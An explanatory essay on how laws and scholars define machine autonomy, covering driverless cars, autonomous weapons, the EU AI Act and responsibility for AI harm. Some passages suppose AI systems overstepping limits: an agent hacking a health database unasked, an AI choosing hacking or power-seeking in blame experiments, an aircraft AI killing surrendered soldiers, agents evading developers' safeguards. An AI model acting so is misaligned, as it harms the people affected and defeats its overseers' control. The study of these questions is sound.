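Legal definitions of autonomy, like the engineers' levels, depend mostly on what people do while a machine runs. But they also determine who needs a permit and who is responsible for an accident. The most detailed definitions are for vehicles and weapons. General AI laws also mention autonomy, but the term has much less legal effect in them.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

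Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which the UK Parliament passed in May 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

"Control" here means only control of the vehicle's motion. A passenger who changes a driverless taxi's destination halfway through a trip gives it real-time human input, but the taxi's equipment still controls its motion, so it travels autonomously. The Act is more lenient on this point than the Etzionis' definition, but stricter about supervision. If an employee at a remote center watches the taxi's cameras, ready to brake, the taxi is not traveling autonomously, even if the employee never intervenes. Staff who only respond when a car alerts them are probably not monitoring it in this sense, because nobody is watching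 before the alert.

The definition also depends on why a person is watching. A passenger enjoying the view makes no legal difference, but a driver who must watch the road while the car steers itself does. The law firm Slaughter and May therefore expects "hands off, eyes on" features to fall outside the definition, in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. This boundary is roughly the one between SAE's levels 2 and 3.

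The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe looked at her phone for much of the trip, and at those moments nobody was monitoring the road. Under a literal reading of the Act's definition, her inattention might have made the car autonomous. But a vehicle needs more than autonomous travel to pass the Act's "self-driving test". Someone must have designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Uber's car relied on an attentive operator, so it would presumably have failed.

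"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State must publish principles for judging safety. These must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Each authorization has to name the features that pass the test, how people switch them on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which they work. A car might therefore count as self-driving on a dry motorway but not in a snowy village. This approach is sensible because "autonomous" means little until someone specifies the task.

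### What a British authorization requires

Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person or company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. This entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. Other duties depend on which of two kinds of feature the vehicle has.

A "user-in-charge" feature requires a person in the vehicle who could drive. She doesn't have to watch the road, but the regulator may require the car to be able to issue a "transition demand" for her to take over within a set period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself safely during that time, and must deal safely with the situation if she never responds. The car can count as autonomous because she is not monitoring it now, even though she may have to take over in a minute.

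A "no-user-in-charge" feature needs nobody in the vehicle who could take over. For these journeys, the Act lets the government set up a licensing scheme, under which an operator has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. This duty comes close to monitoring. If an operator assigned each car a remote employee who was ready to brake at any second, the cars would no longer meet the definition of traveling "autonomously". Operators can presumably avoid this by detecting most problems with software, or by having staff who respond to problems without standing by to drive.

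The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw an authorization if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. A car whose learning rule gradually raised its top speed above the legal limit could therefore lose its authorization, whether or not anyone thought it had gone beyond its programmers' guidelines.

None of these duties applied as of June 2026, because the sections that contain them, including the definition, had not yet come into force.

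### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the department's own staff and is not a statute. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted earlier, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

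The British rule treats supervision in the opposite way. A car is not autonomous under the Act if someone is supervising it and ready to switch it off, but a weapon supervised like this is still autonomous under the directive. Each definition suits its purpose, because the Act determines when a driver may look away and the directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny.

The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new one drops "human". The change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) also points out in a working paper. A second machine therefore can't be the operator, though the new wording alone might suggest that it could.

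The directive's other category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which can engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the two categories differ in who selects the target, and it is unclear how the department interprets "specific target groups".

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how an operator uses it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, gives the example of a missile that can recognize enemy tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If she instead fires the same missile, with the same hardware and software, to circle over an area and find a tank on its own, it can count as autonomous.

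She gives no input after launch in either case, so the Etzionis' definition does not distinguish the two. The directive does, because it takes into account one kind of advance instruction, the choice of target. Scherer goes further and counts any advance direction against a weapon's autonomy.

### Duties and exemptions

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The weapons must also pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

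The main consequence of labeling a weapon "autonomous" is that senior officials must review it. Three of them, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment can require a new review.

One exemption from that review covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. An example is a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The exemption applies only to "materiel targets", meaning objects, so a similar gun that targeted people would still need approval at both stages.

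The directive also completely excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and unguided munitions, among other things. It therefore does not cover an unarmed drone, even one that flies itself for a week.

### The Red Cross definition and the Geneva text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a definition close to the Pentagon's. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person who activated it therefore doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

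Governments have discussed a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that international discussions still had no single accepted definition. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted one by consensus as part of a report. Paragraph 25 of the report, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), defines such a system as at least one weapon combined with technological components, all "operating together", which can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

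In the negotiators' provisional text from November 2024, a system had to "identify and/or select" a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the word "identify" was the subject of one of the liveliest disputes at a session the next year. The final text requires all three functions. A weapon that selects among targets people have already identified would have met the 2024 wording, but may not meet the final one.

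The experts also had to decide how much a person can settle in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, stated that a weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Before the experts adopted the final text, their chair recorded a more detailed understanding, which appears in a United Nations transcript. Under this understanding, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

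Suppose a commander sees six tanks on a bridge and sends a weapon to destroy those six. She seems to have chosen a specific group, so this use would probably fall outside the definition. If she programs the weapon to destroy any tank it finds in the valley, that use falls inside the definition. An order to destroy "the tanks near the bridge", given an hour after she last saw them, falls between these cases. By then some may have left and others arrived, and the weapon would have to determine which ones she meant.

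### Capability and purpose

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. The experts had considered and rejected proposals about design purpose and primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the definition by describing an armed drone that finds its own targets as a surveillance aircraft.

Sari objects that capability is a very broad test for networks. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest weapon may fire. These parts can change from one attack to the next. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded things such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text uses only "operating together". Read literally, this could include sensors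 that only might contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to put those sensors through the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

The emphasis on capability also fits awkwardly with the exception for specific groups. A missile that can find tanks on its own keeps that ability when a soldier picks the tank for it, so it always meets the definition if only capability matters. If the soldier's choice excludes the missile, the definition also depends on use, as it does under the American policy. The experts may have agreed more easily because the text allows both readings.

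### Whether a land mine is covered

An ordinary anti-personnel mine meets the Pentagon's definition, at least on the broad reading that Lundgren and Wood criticize. But the directive lists mines among its exemptions, so whether they meet the definition has no practical effect inside the department.

The ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) also counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among autonomous weapons already in use. On this view, a mine's pressure plate is its sensor, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to trigger it.

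The Geneva wording is harder to apply to a mine. A mine can kill without anyone operating it, and its pressure plate and explosive are plausibly a weapon and a component operating together. It is less clear whether a mine does any "identifying" or "selecting". It cannot tell a soldier from a farmer or an animal, so it identifies a target only in the sense that a thermostat identifies a cold room. Someone who thinks identification requires telling one kind of thing from another will exclude the mine. The case for including a mine that analyzed footsteps and ignored animals would be much stronger.

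The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) suggested banning autonomous weapons that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses nearly the same phrase to define them. Under the proposal, whether a human body sets off a weapon would matter more than whether "selecting" is the right word for what happens inside it.

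Mines are still regulated when rules on autonomy leave them out, because the 1997 treaty and a protocol to the Geneva convention already cover them. But those agreements bind only the states that joined them.

### What governments agreed in November

Besides a definition, the experts' report includes a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, and provisions on accountability. The chair listed these elements in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and described the report as the result of 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

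Support for the consensus was weaker than that list suggests. Russia's delegate said his country saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Turkey stated for the record that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. In August the ICRC had criticized the draft report because it did not ban weapons that target people and negotiators had removed a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

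On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes it as opening a path toward an agreement. For now, paragraph 25 is a shared description that creates no duties.

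### Electronic persons

In a resolution of February 16, 2017, on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament proposed defining a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world, "independently of external control or influence". Parliament added that this autonomy is purely technological, and that its degree depends on how sophisticated the robot's designers made its interaction with its environment.

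The Parliament can't have meant the phrase about influence literally. A robot that senses its surroundings is influenced by them, so a literal reading would exclude every useful robot, yet the Parliament listed sensors and adaptation to the environment among the features of a "smart robot". It also listed learning from experience, but only as an optional feature.

The resolution raised the concern that existing law might not identify who should pay when a robot's own decisions cause harm. Among several remedies, it asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, making them "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Companies already have legal personality without being conscious, so a robot would not need a mind to have this status, but it would need money to pay for the damage. The resolution's other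 proposals, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, could have provided that money, but they could also have compensated victims without making the robot a person.

A resolution of this kind cannot create law, and the Commission never proposed the new status. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it, arguing among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. The Parliament changed course in October 2020. In a resolution on liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

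European law has since kept liability with people and companies. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, covers software. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects it. So if a car learns to speed, its manufacturer can't defend itself just by showing that the car was set to a lower speed when it left the factory.

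### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

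The definition closely follows one that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. In a later memorandum, the OECD explains autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated a task to it.

"Varying levels" sets a very low threshold. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, exclude systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input can still qualify if it produces the output by itself. A chatbot that acts only when someone asks it a question therefore has enough autonomy, and so does a coding agent that asks for approval at every step.

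The requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs excludes far more systems than the autonomy requirement does. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically by rules that people wrote. A simple thermostat can run all winter untouched, which makes it much more independent than the chatbot, but it falls outside the Act because it follows a fixed rule. A thermostat that learns a household's habits may be covered, though the Act would impose few duties on its maker.

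Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 14 requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The Act has no scale of autonomy levels, so developers have to work out which measures suit their system.

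The bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Autonomy is also a factor in how the Act classifies the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the model's capabilities as measured by evaluations, including its adaptability to new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. Other criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users.

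Since August 2025, a developer whose model is in this class has had to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Annex doesn't explain how to measure a model's autonomy, which is difficult because developers put approval settings in the software around the model, not in the model itself. An evaluator can measure what the model could do without help, but that is closer to METR's time horizon than to operational independence.

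### Singapore's guidance on agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organizations that use AI agents. The framework treats an agent's autonomy, like its access to tools and data, as something an organization can limit before deployment. It recommends that people approve important steps, such as those that are hard to reverse, and warns that approvers may come to trust an agent too much.

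An organization following this advice might let a personal agent that handles money check prices unattended but require approval for every payment. It would not need to decide whether the agent as a whole is "autonomous". This avoids much of the trouble with definitions, but it only works when the organization knows in advance which actions are important.

### The conditions that laws use

All of these definitions rely on some version of operational independence, but they differ in which human activity has to be absent.

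| Text | What people are not doing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Controlling the vehicle's motion, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately | Statute; definition not in force as of June 2026 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Intervening further in the selection and engagement of targets | Binding policy inside the department |
| Geneva experts' paragraph 25 | Intervening as operators while the system identifies, selects and engages a target | None yet |
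| European Parliament's 2017 resolution | Controlling or influencing the robot's decisions from outside | None |
| EU AI Act | Doing all of the work by hand | Regulation; duties start in stages |

Control of internal state plays only a minor part in these definitions. The AI Act and the 2017 resolution both mention adaptation or learning, but neither requires a machine to learn. The product liability directive takes learning into account after a machine has caused harm, but does not call the machine autonomous. None of the definitions requires a system's next state to depend partly on its earlier one.

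None of these legal definitions requires goal autonomy. The AI Act refers to a system's "explicit or implicit objectives" but does not specify who must set them. Under the Geneva text, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if people choose the category of targets. A law that required a machine to have goals of its own would probably apply to no car or weapon in use today, and a court would first have to decide what makes a goal the machine's own.

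No legal definition here uses self-maintenance either. The 2017 resolution lists the absence of biological life among the features of a smart robot. The closest thing to a self-maintenance criterion is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which lists the ability to self-replicate among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risk. The code treats this ability as a possible danger to test for, and a model without it can still be part of an autonomous system.

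## When autonomy is a reason for special governance

Ordinary law already deals with chainsaws, elevators and other dangerous machines through safety standards, inspections and lawsuits. A special rule for autonomous machines therefore needs a reason beyond the danger they pose. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) distinguishes three concerns. Driverless cars create practical risks that existing rules do not manage well. Autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether a machine should make some decisions at all. When public authorities let algorithms decide people's rights, the decisions may lack legitimacy.

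Better engineering would help with some of these problems more than others. If driverless cars become much safer than human drivers, there will be little reason left to restrict them. But a weapon that never hit the wrong target would still kill people whom nobody had chosen, and a benefits office whose software was always right might still owe applicants a hearing before a person.

### Roads without drivers

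Cars are already dangerous with human drivers, whose errors cause most of the more than one million traffic deaths each year. Driverless cars create a new difficulty because traffic law works through drivers. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and fines and license suspensions exist to change how people drive.

American states have different rules about who is responsible for a driverless car, Chesterman reports. Georgia treats the person who causes the car to move as its operator. Texas holds the owner of the driving system responsible for traffic violations. Under Tennessee's traffic code, the driving system is the driver while it is switched on. Australia's National Transport Commission has suggested notices that order improvements, and a regulator could also withdraw a car's permission to drive. Chesterman thinks that traffic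 violations may come to look less like moral failings and more like "errors to be debugged".

Operational independence is the condition that matters here, because the gap in the law arises when nobody is driving. A car that learned from experience, or even had its own goals, would not create that gap as long as a person drove it.

### Choosing whom to kill

In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the prospect of machines making life-and-death decisions "morally repugnant". Many who share this view think a person should decide to use lethal force and answer for it afterward. Their concern is also about operational independence, but only in choosing whom to attack, so it does not apply to a drone that flies itself to a target its pilot chose.

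Chesterman draws a lesson from attempts to regulate mercenaries. A 1989 treaty defined a mercenary as someone who fights mainly out of "the desire for private gain". Few states signed it, and private motives are hard to prove. The Montreux Document of 2008 instead stressed that states keep their legal obligations when they hire private military companies, and that they must not outsource some activities.

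A rule that applied only to weapons with goals of their own would have the same weakness as the 1989 treaty, because a court would have to establish the machine's internal state. Listing the decisions that people must make themselves is easier.

### Decisions by public authorities

In 2015 Australia introduced a program called "Robo-debt" to calculate and collect welfare overpayments. It applied its rules consistently, but the rules left out parts of a complicated law, and around one in five people received debt notices incorrectly. Chesterman says that programs like this, which apply rules written by people, would not normally count as truly autonomous. But a rule as simple as a thermostat's can produce a wrongful debt notice, so a threshold that required learning or goals would miss one of the clearest examples of the problem.

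Some laws already reserve public decisions for people. In 2018 an English tax tribunal considered a late-filing penalty that followed a computer-generated notice. The statute allowed "an officer of the Board" to issue such notices, and the judge held that this meant a "flesh and blood" officer. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives the person affected a right to human intervention.

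Chesterman doubts that the law could require a person to approve every automated decision beforehand, because approval would soon become routine. Letting people challenge a decision before a human reviewer is more practical. Whether they can do so depends on how the authority handles complaints, which examining the program will not reveal.

### When nobody may fairly be blamed

There may be another reason for special rules. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is fairly to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

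1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Control requires being able to predict how the machine will behave.
3. If a machine changes its own rules in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Therefore, neither is responsible for what it does in that case.

With ordinary products, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An elevator system that learns traffic patterns doesn't fit this arrangement. If it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias also imagines a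 robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child.

The argument's weak point is its move from particular cases to responsibility in general. Matthias says that a system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make errors. The elevator company can predict that some passenger will get stuck, even if it can't predict which one. It could program the system to send a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, and it may well be negligent if it doesn't. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate issue. For liability law it may be the main one, since a company can take precautions against a kind of accident without foreseeing each instance.

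Blameless accidents also happen without autonomy. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a remote-controlled Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Learning machines might make such cases much more common, which would be a reason to arrange compensation in advance.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, presents a harder case. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, without making any targeting error. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face war crime charges.

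Sparrow considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk, as he does when he orders artillery fire that may land off target. But if the machine really chose its target, he would be punished for a decision he did not control. The machine itself can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

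He compares these machines to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument requires more than operational independence. He says weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. The aircraft in his example acts on something like its own beliefs and ends, so it comes much closer to goal autonomy. Yet he also objects to anti-personnel mines, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. A mine has no ends, and one can blame the soldiers who laid it, so the objection to mines is that no one chose the victim, which is different from saying that no one can fairly be blamed.

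In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree that someone must be responsible, but reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, and it is fairer than unexpectedly blaming a junior officer. But it seems better suited to resignation or compensation than to criminal guilt, since a general who promises to answer for a massacre she did not order does not become a murderer by promising. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's conclusion more directly, arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

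### The people behind the machine

Gervais (2021) argues in *Towards an Effective Transnational Regulation of AI* that human law can control AI machines only through laws that apply to humans. A fine has no effect on a self-driving taxi, but it may persuade the manufacturer to fix the software. Even Tennessee's law, which calls the driving system a driver, works only if a person or company complies with it.

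Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio add that talk of autonomous machines hides human choices. "The car decided not to brake" is a poor description of the Tempe crash, for example, because Uber's engineers had programmed a delay before hard braking. Chesterman similarly thinks the problem is whether and how people should transfer their authority to make decisions to a machine, rather than "some mysterious quality inherent in the AI system".

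Courts can sometimes find the relevant person. In a case the Singapore International Commercial Court decided in 2019, the trading programs of two companies, Quoine and B2C2, had made seven cryptocurrency trades with each other. A defect in Quoine's software set the price at 250 times the market rate, and Quoine tried to reverse the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. That defense depended on what the other side knew. The judge found that the programs knew nothing and did only what people had programmed them to do, so he asked what B2C2's programmer had known. The programmer could not have known about a mistake that happened later, and Quoine had to pay damages. The judge left open how the law should treat a computer with "a mind of its own".

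These replies show that there is always somebody to regulate, but not that this person could have prevented a particular harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a government health database while working on an ordinary task, although nobody told it to. The law can require the company behind the agent to report the incident, compensate the victims and correct the cause without first establishing blame. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, can compensate victims who would otherwise receive nothing. Criminal punishment, however, normally requires personal fault.

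### Programs that watch programs

Etzioni and Etzioni treat machines as tools, so they want owners, programmers and manufacturers to be liable for harm. They also doubt that people can keep up with learning systems unaided. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* therefore proposes oversight programs called "AI Guardians".

A monitor in a driverless car would stop the car from learning to speed. An auditor would check a hospital system's recommendations to doctors on intensive care. An interrogator would investigate why a company's drones kept crashing. An "ethics bot" would infer a user's values from her past behavior and apply them where the law leaves her a choice, for instance by choosing environmentally friendly fuel.

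A guardian does not have to be more intelligent than the system it monitors. Etzioni and Etzioni compare it to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. A fixed speed cap would be enough to restrain the car that learned to speed. Judging whether a hospital's recommendation was sound is much harder, and a program that did it could make the same mistakes as the one it audited.

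The Etzionis also propose an enforcer that could suspend a military contractor's clearance if the contractor ignored repeated warnings about hacking. A program would then be exercising public authority, which is one of the problems Chesterman describes. By the Etzionis' definition, a guardian that intervenes without waiting for a person is also an autonomous machine.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) distinguishes weapons that need a human command to fire, weapons that a human can override, and fully autonomous weapons. It supports a pause in development while countries negotiate, and suggests exploring a ban on the fully autonomous kind. Oversight systems called guardians would prevent other weapons from attacking mosques, schools and dams, or from relying on a single source of intelligence. They could also stop an attack within a split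 second if a child ran into the target area. Humans would have authority over both the weapons and the guardians, and could shut down every weapon when the enemy surrendered.

This division of labor makes sense, because people are too slow to make some decisions and programs should not make the final decision on others. But a reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* objects that the main dispute is about how much "meaningful human control" a weapon needs, even if a person approves or can override its attacks, rather than about banning full autonomy. The Etzionis' levels specify a person's role, but not whether she has enough time and information to make a real decision.

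### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people assign responsibility. Participants from the UK and the US read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

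The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy across three groups of just over 50 people. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In another, he only told it to make money, and it chose hacking. In the last, the AI decided on its own to seek power and hacked the accounts to get the funds.

| What the AI chose | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
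|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Once the AI chose the means, people held it more responsible than the user. Having the AI also choose the goal made almost no further difference. Executive autonomy therefore seems to matter more to the public than goal autonomy, which some philosophers treat as the important boundary.

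The comparison is flawed because the user's request also changed, from ordering a crime in the first version to asking for something innocent in the second. He would deserve less blame in the second even if the AI's autonomy didn't matter. The third experiment helps a little by swapping the roles. When an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, people rated the human as the greater cause, just as they had when a human gave the order to an AI. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the AI's rating as a cause was under 30, compared with 51 for a human who made the same request of an AI. People apparently expect more of someone who sets an AI to work than of an AI that gives a person a task.

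In the fourth experiment, a developer had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause, and the user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same.

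Carro and Lagnado note that legal judgments about causation often rest on common sense. If jurors think like these participants, a lawyer might reduce a user's apparent responsibility just by describing the AI as several components. All five experiments used variations on a single story and measured whom people blame, not whom they should blame. Still, the results are a reason to write down who is liable instead of leaving it to intuition.

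### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limit on autonomy itself. It ranks agents on five levels by how much of a program an AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two branches. At the third, it selects a tool and its settings, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

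Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control. At the four lower levels, developers determine what code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that developers did not foresee, or get around their safeguards. The paper examines 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and concludes that risks to safety, security and privacy increase with autonomy.

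They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example strongly supports human control over nuclear weapons. It is less relevant to an agent that edits a website, where someone can usually reverse a mistake.

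Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they also say that agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy because they need less guidance. Their evidence that risk rises too is a review of research and products, which includes no measured accident rates. Some people want to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match humans across most tasks, in the hope that it would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

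The definition of "fully autonomous" is also hard to apply. A coding agent writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top level even if it waits for its developer's approval. Elsewhere, the paper limits the term to agents that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a test computer with no internet connection would then not be fully autonomous, if the confinement worked. The proposal is more convincing as a demand for reliable constraints, and Mitchell and colleagues call for dependable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits.

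### Six machines and four thresholds

An autonomy threshold is the point at which a rule begins to apply to a machine because of its autonomy. Sartor and Omicini (2016), in *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*, find three concepts of autonomy in debates on regulation: acting without outside direction, learning, and having an internal structure that shapes the response to a stimulus. The first is operational independence, and the other two mostly concern internal state. The table adds goals and self-maintenance to these two conditions and applies all four to the six machines.

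| Machine | Operational independence | Control of internal state | Goal autonomy | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, unless someone turns the dial | Barely: the heater may stay on because it was on | No: occupants set the temperature | No: it repairs nothing |
| Land mine | Yes: nobody directs it once armed | Barely: it stays armed until triggered | No: soldiers gave it its purpose | No: its case merely lasts |
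| Robot vacuum | Yes, while cleaning | Yes: its map affects its route | No: its makers chose cleaning | A trace: it recharges itself |
| Driverless taxi | Mostly: staff sometimes help | Yes: it keeps a plan and updates it | No: passengers choose destinations | No: workers charge and repair it |
| Coding agent | Only between approvals | Yes: saved notes change its later work | No: it chooses steps toward a given task | No: others run its computers |
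| Personal agent | Yes for research, no for purchases | Yes: it keeps standing assignments | Doubtful: it makes unrequested suggestions, but to help its user | No: OpenAI runs its computer |

A rule based on operational independence would rightly cover the mine and the taxi, but it would also cover the thermostat and the vacuum. It would miss the coding agent whenever the agent stopped for approval, even if the developer approved everything without reading it. It would cover the personal agent's read-only research but not its purchases, which are more likely to cost the user money. Within one product, independence can be a poor guide to danger because sensible designers give a machine the most independence where it can do the least damage.

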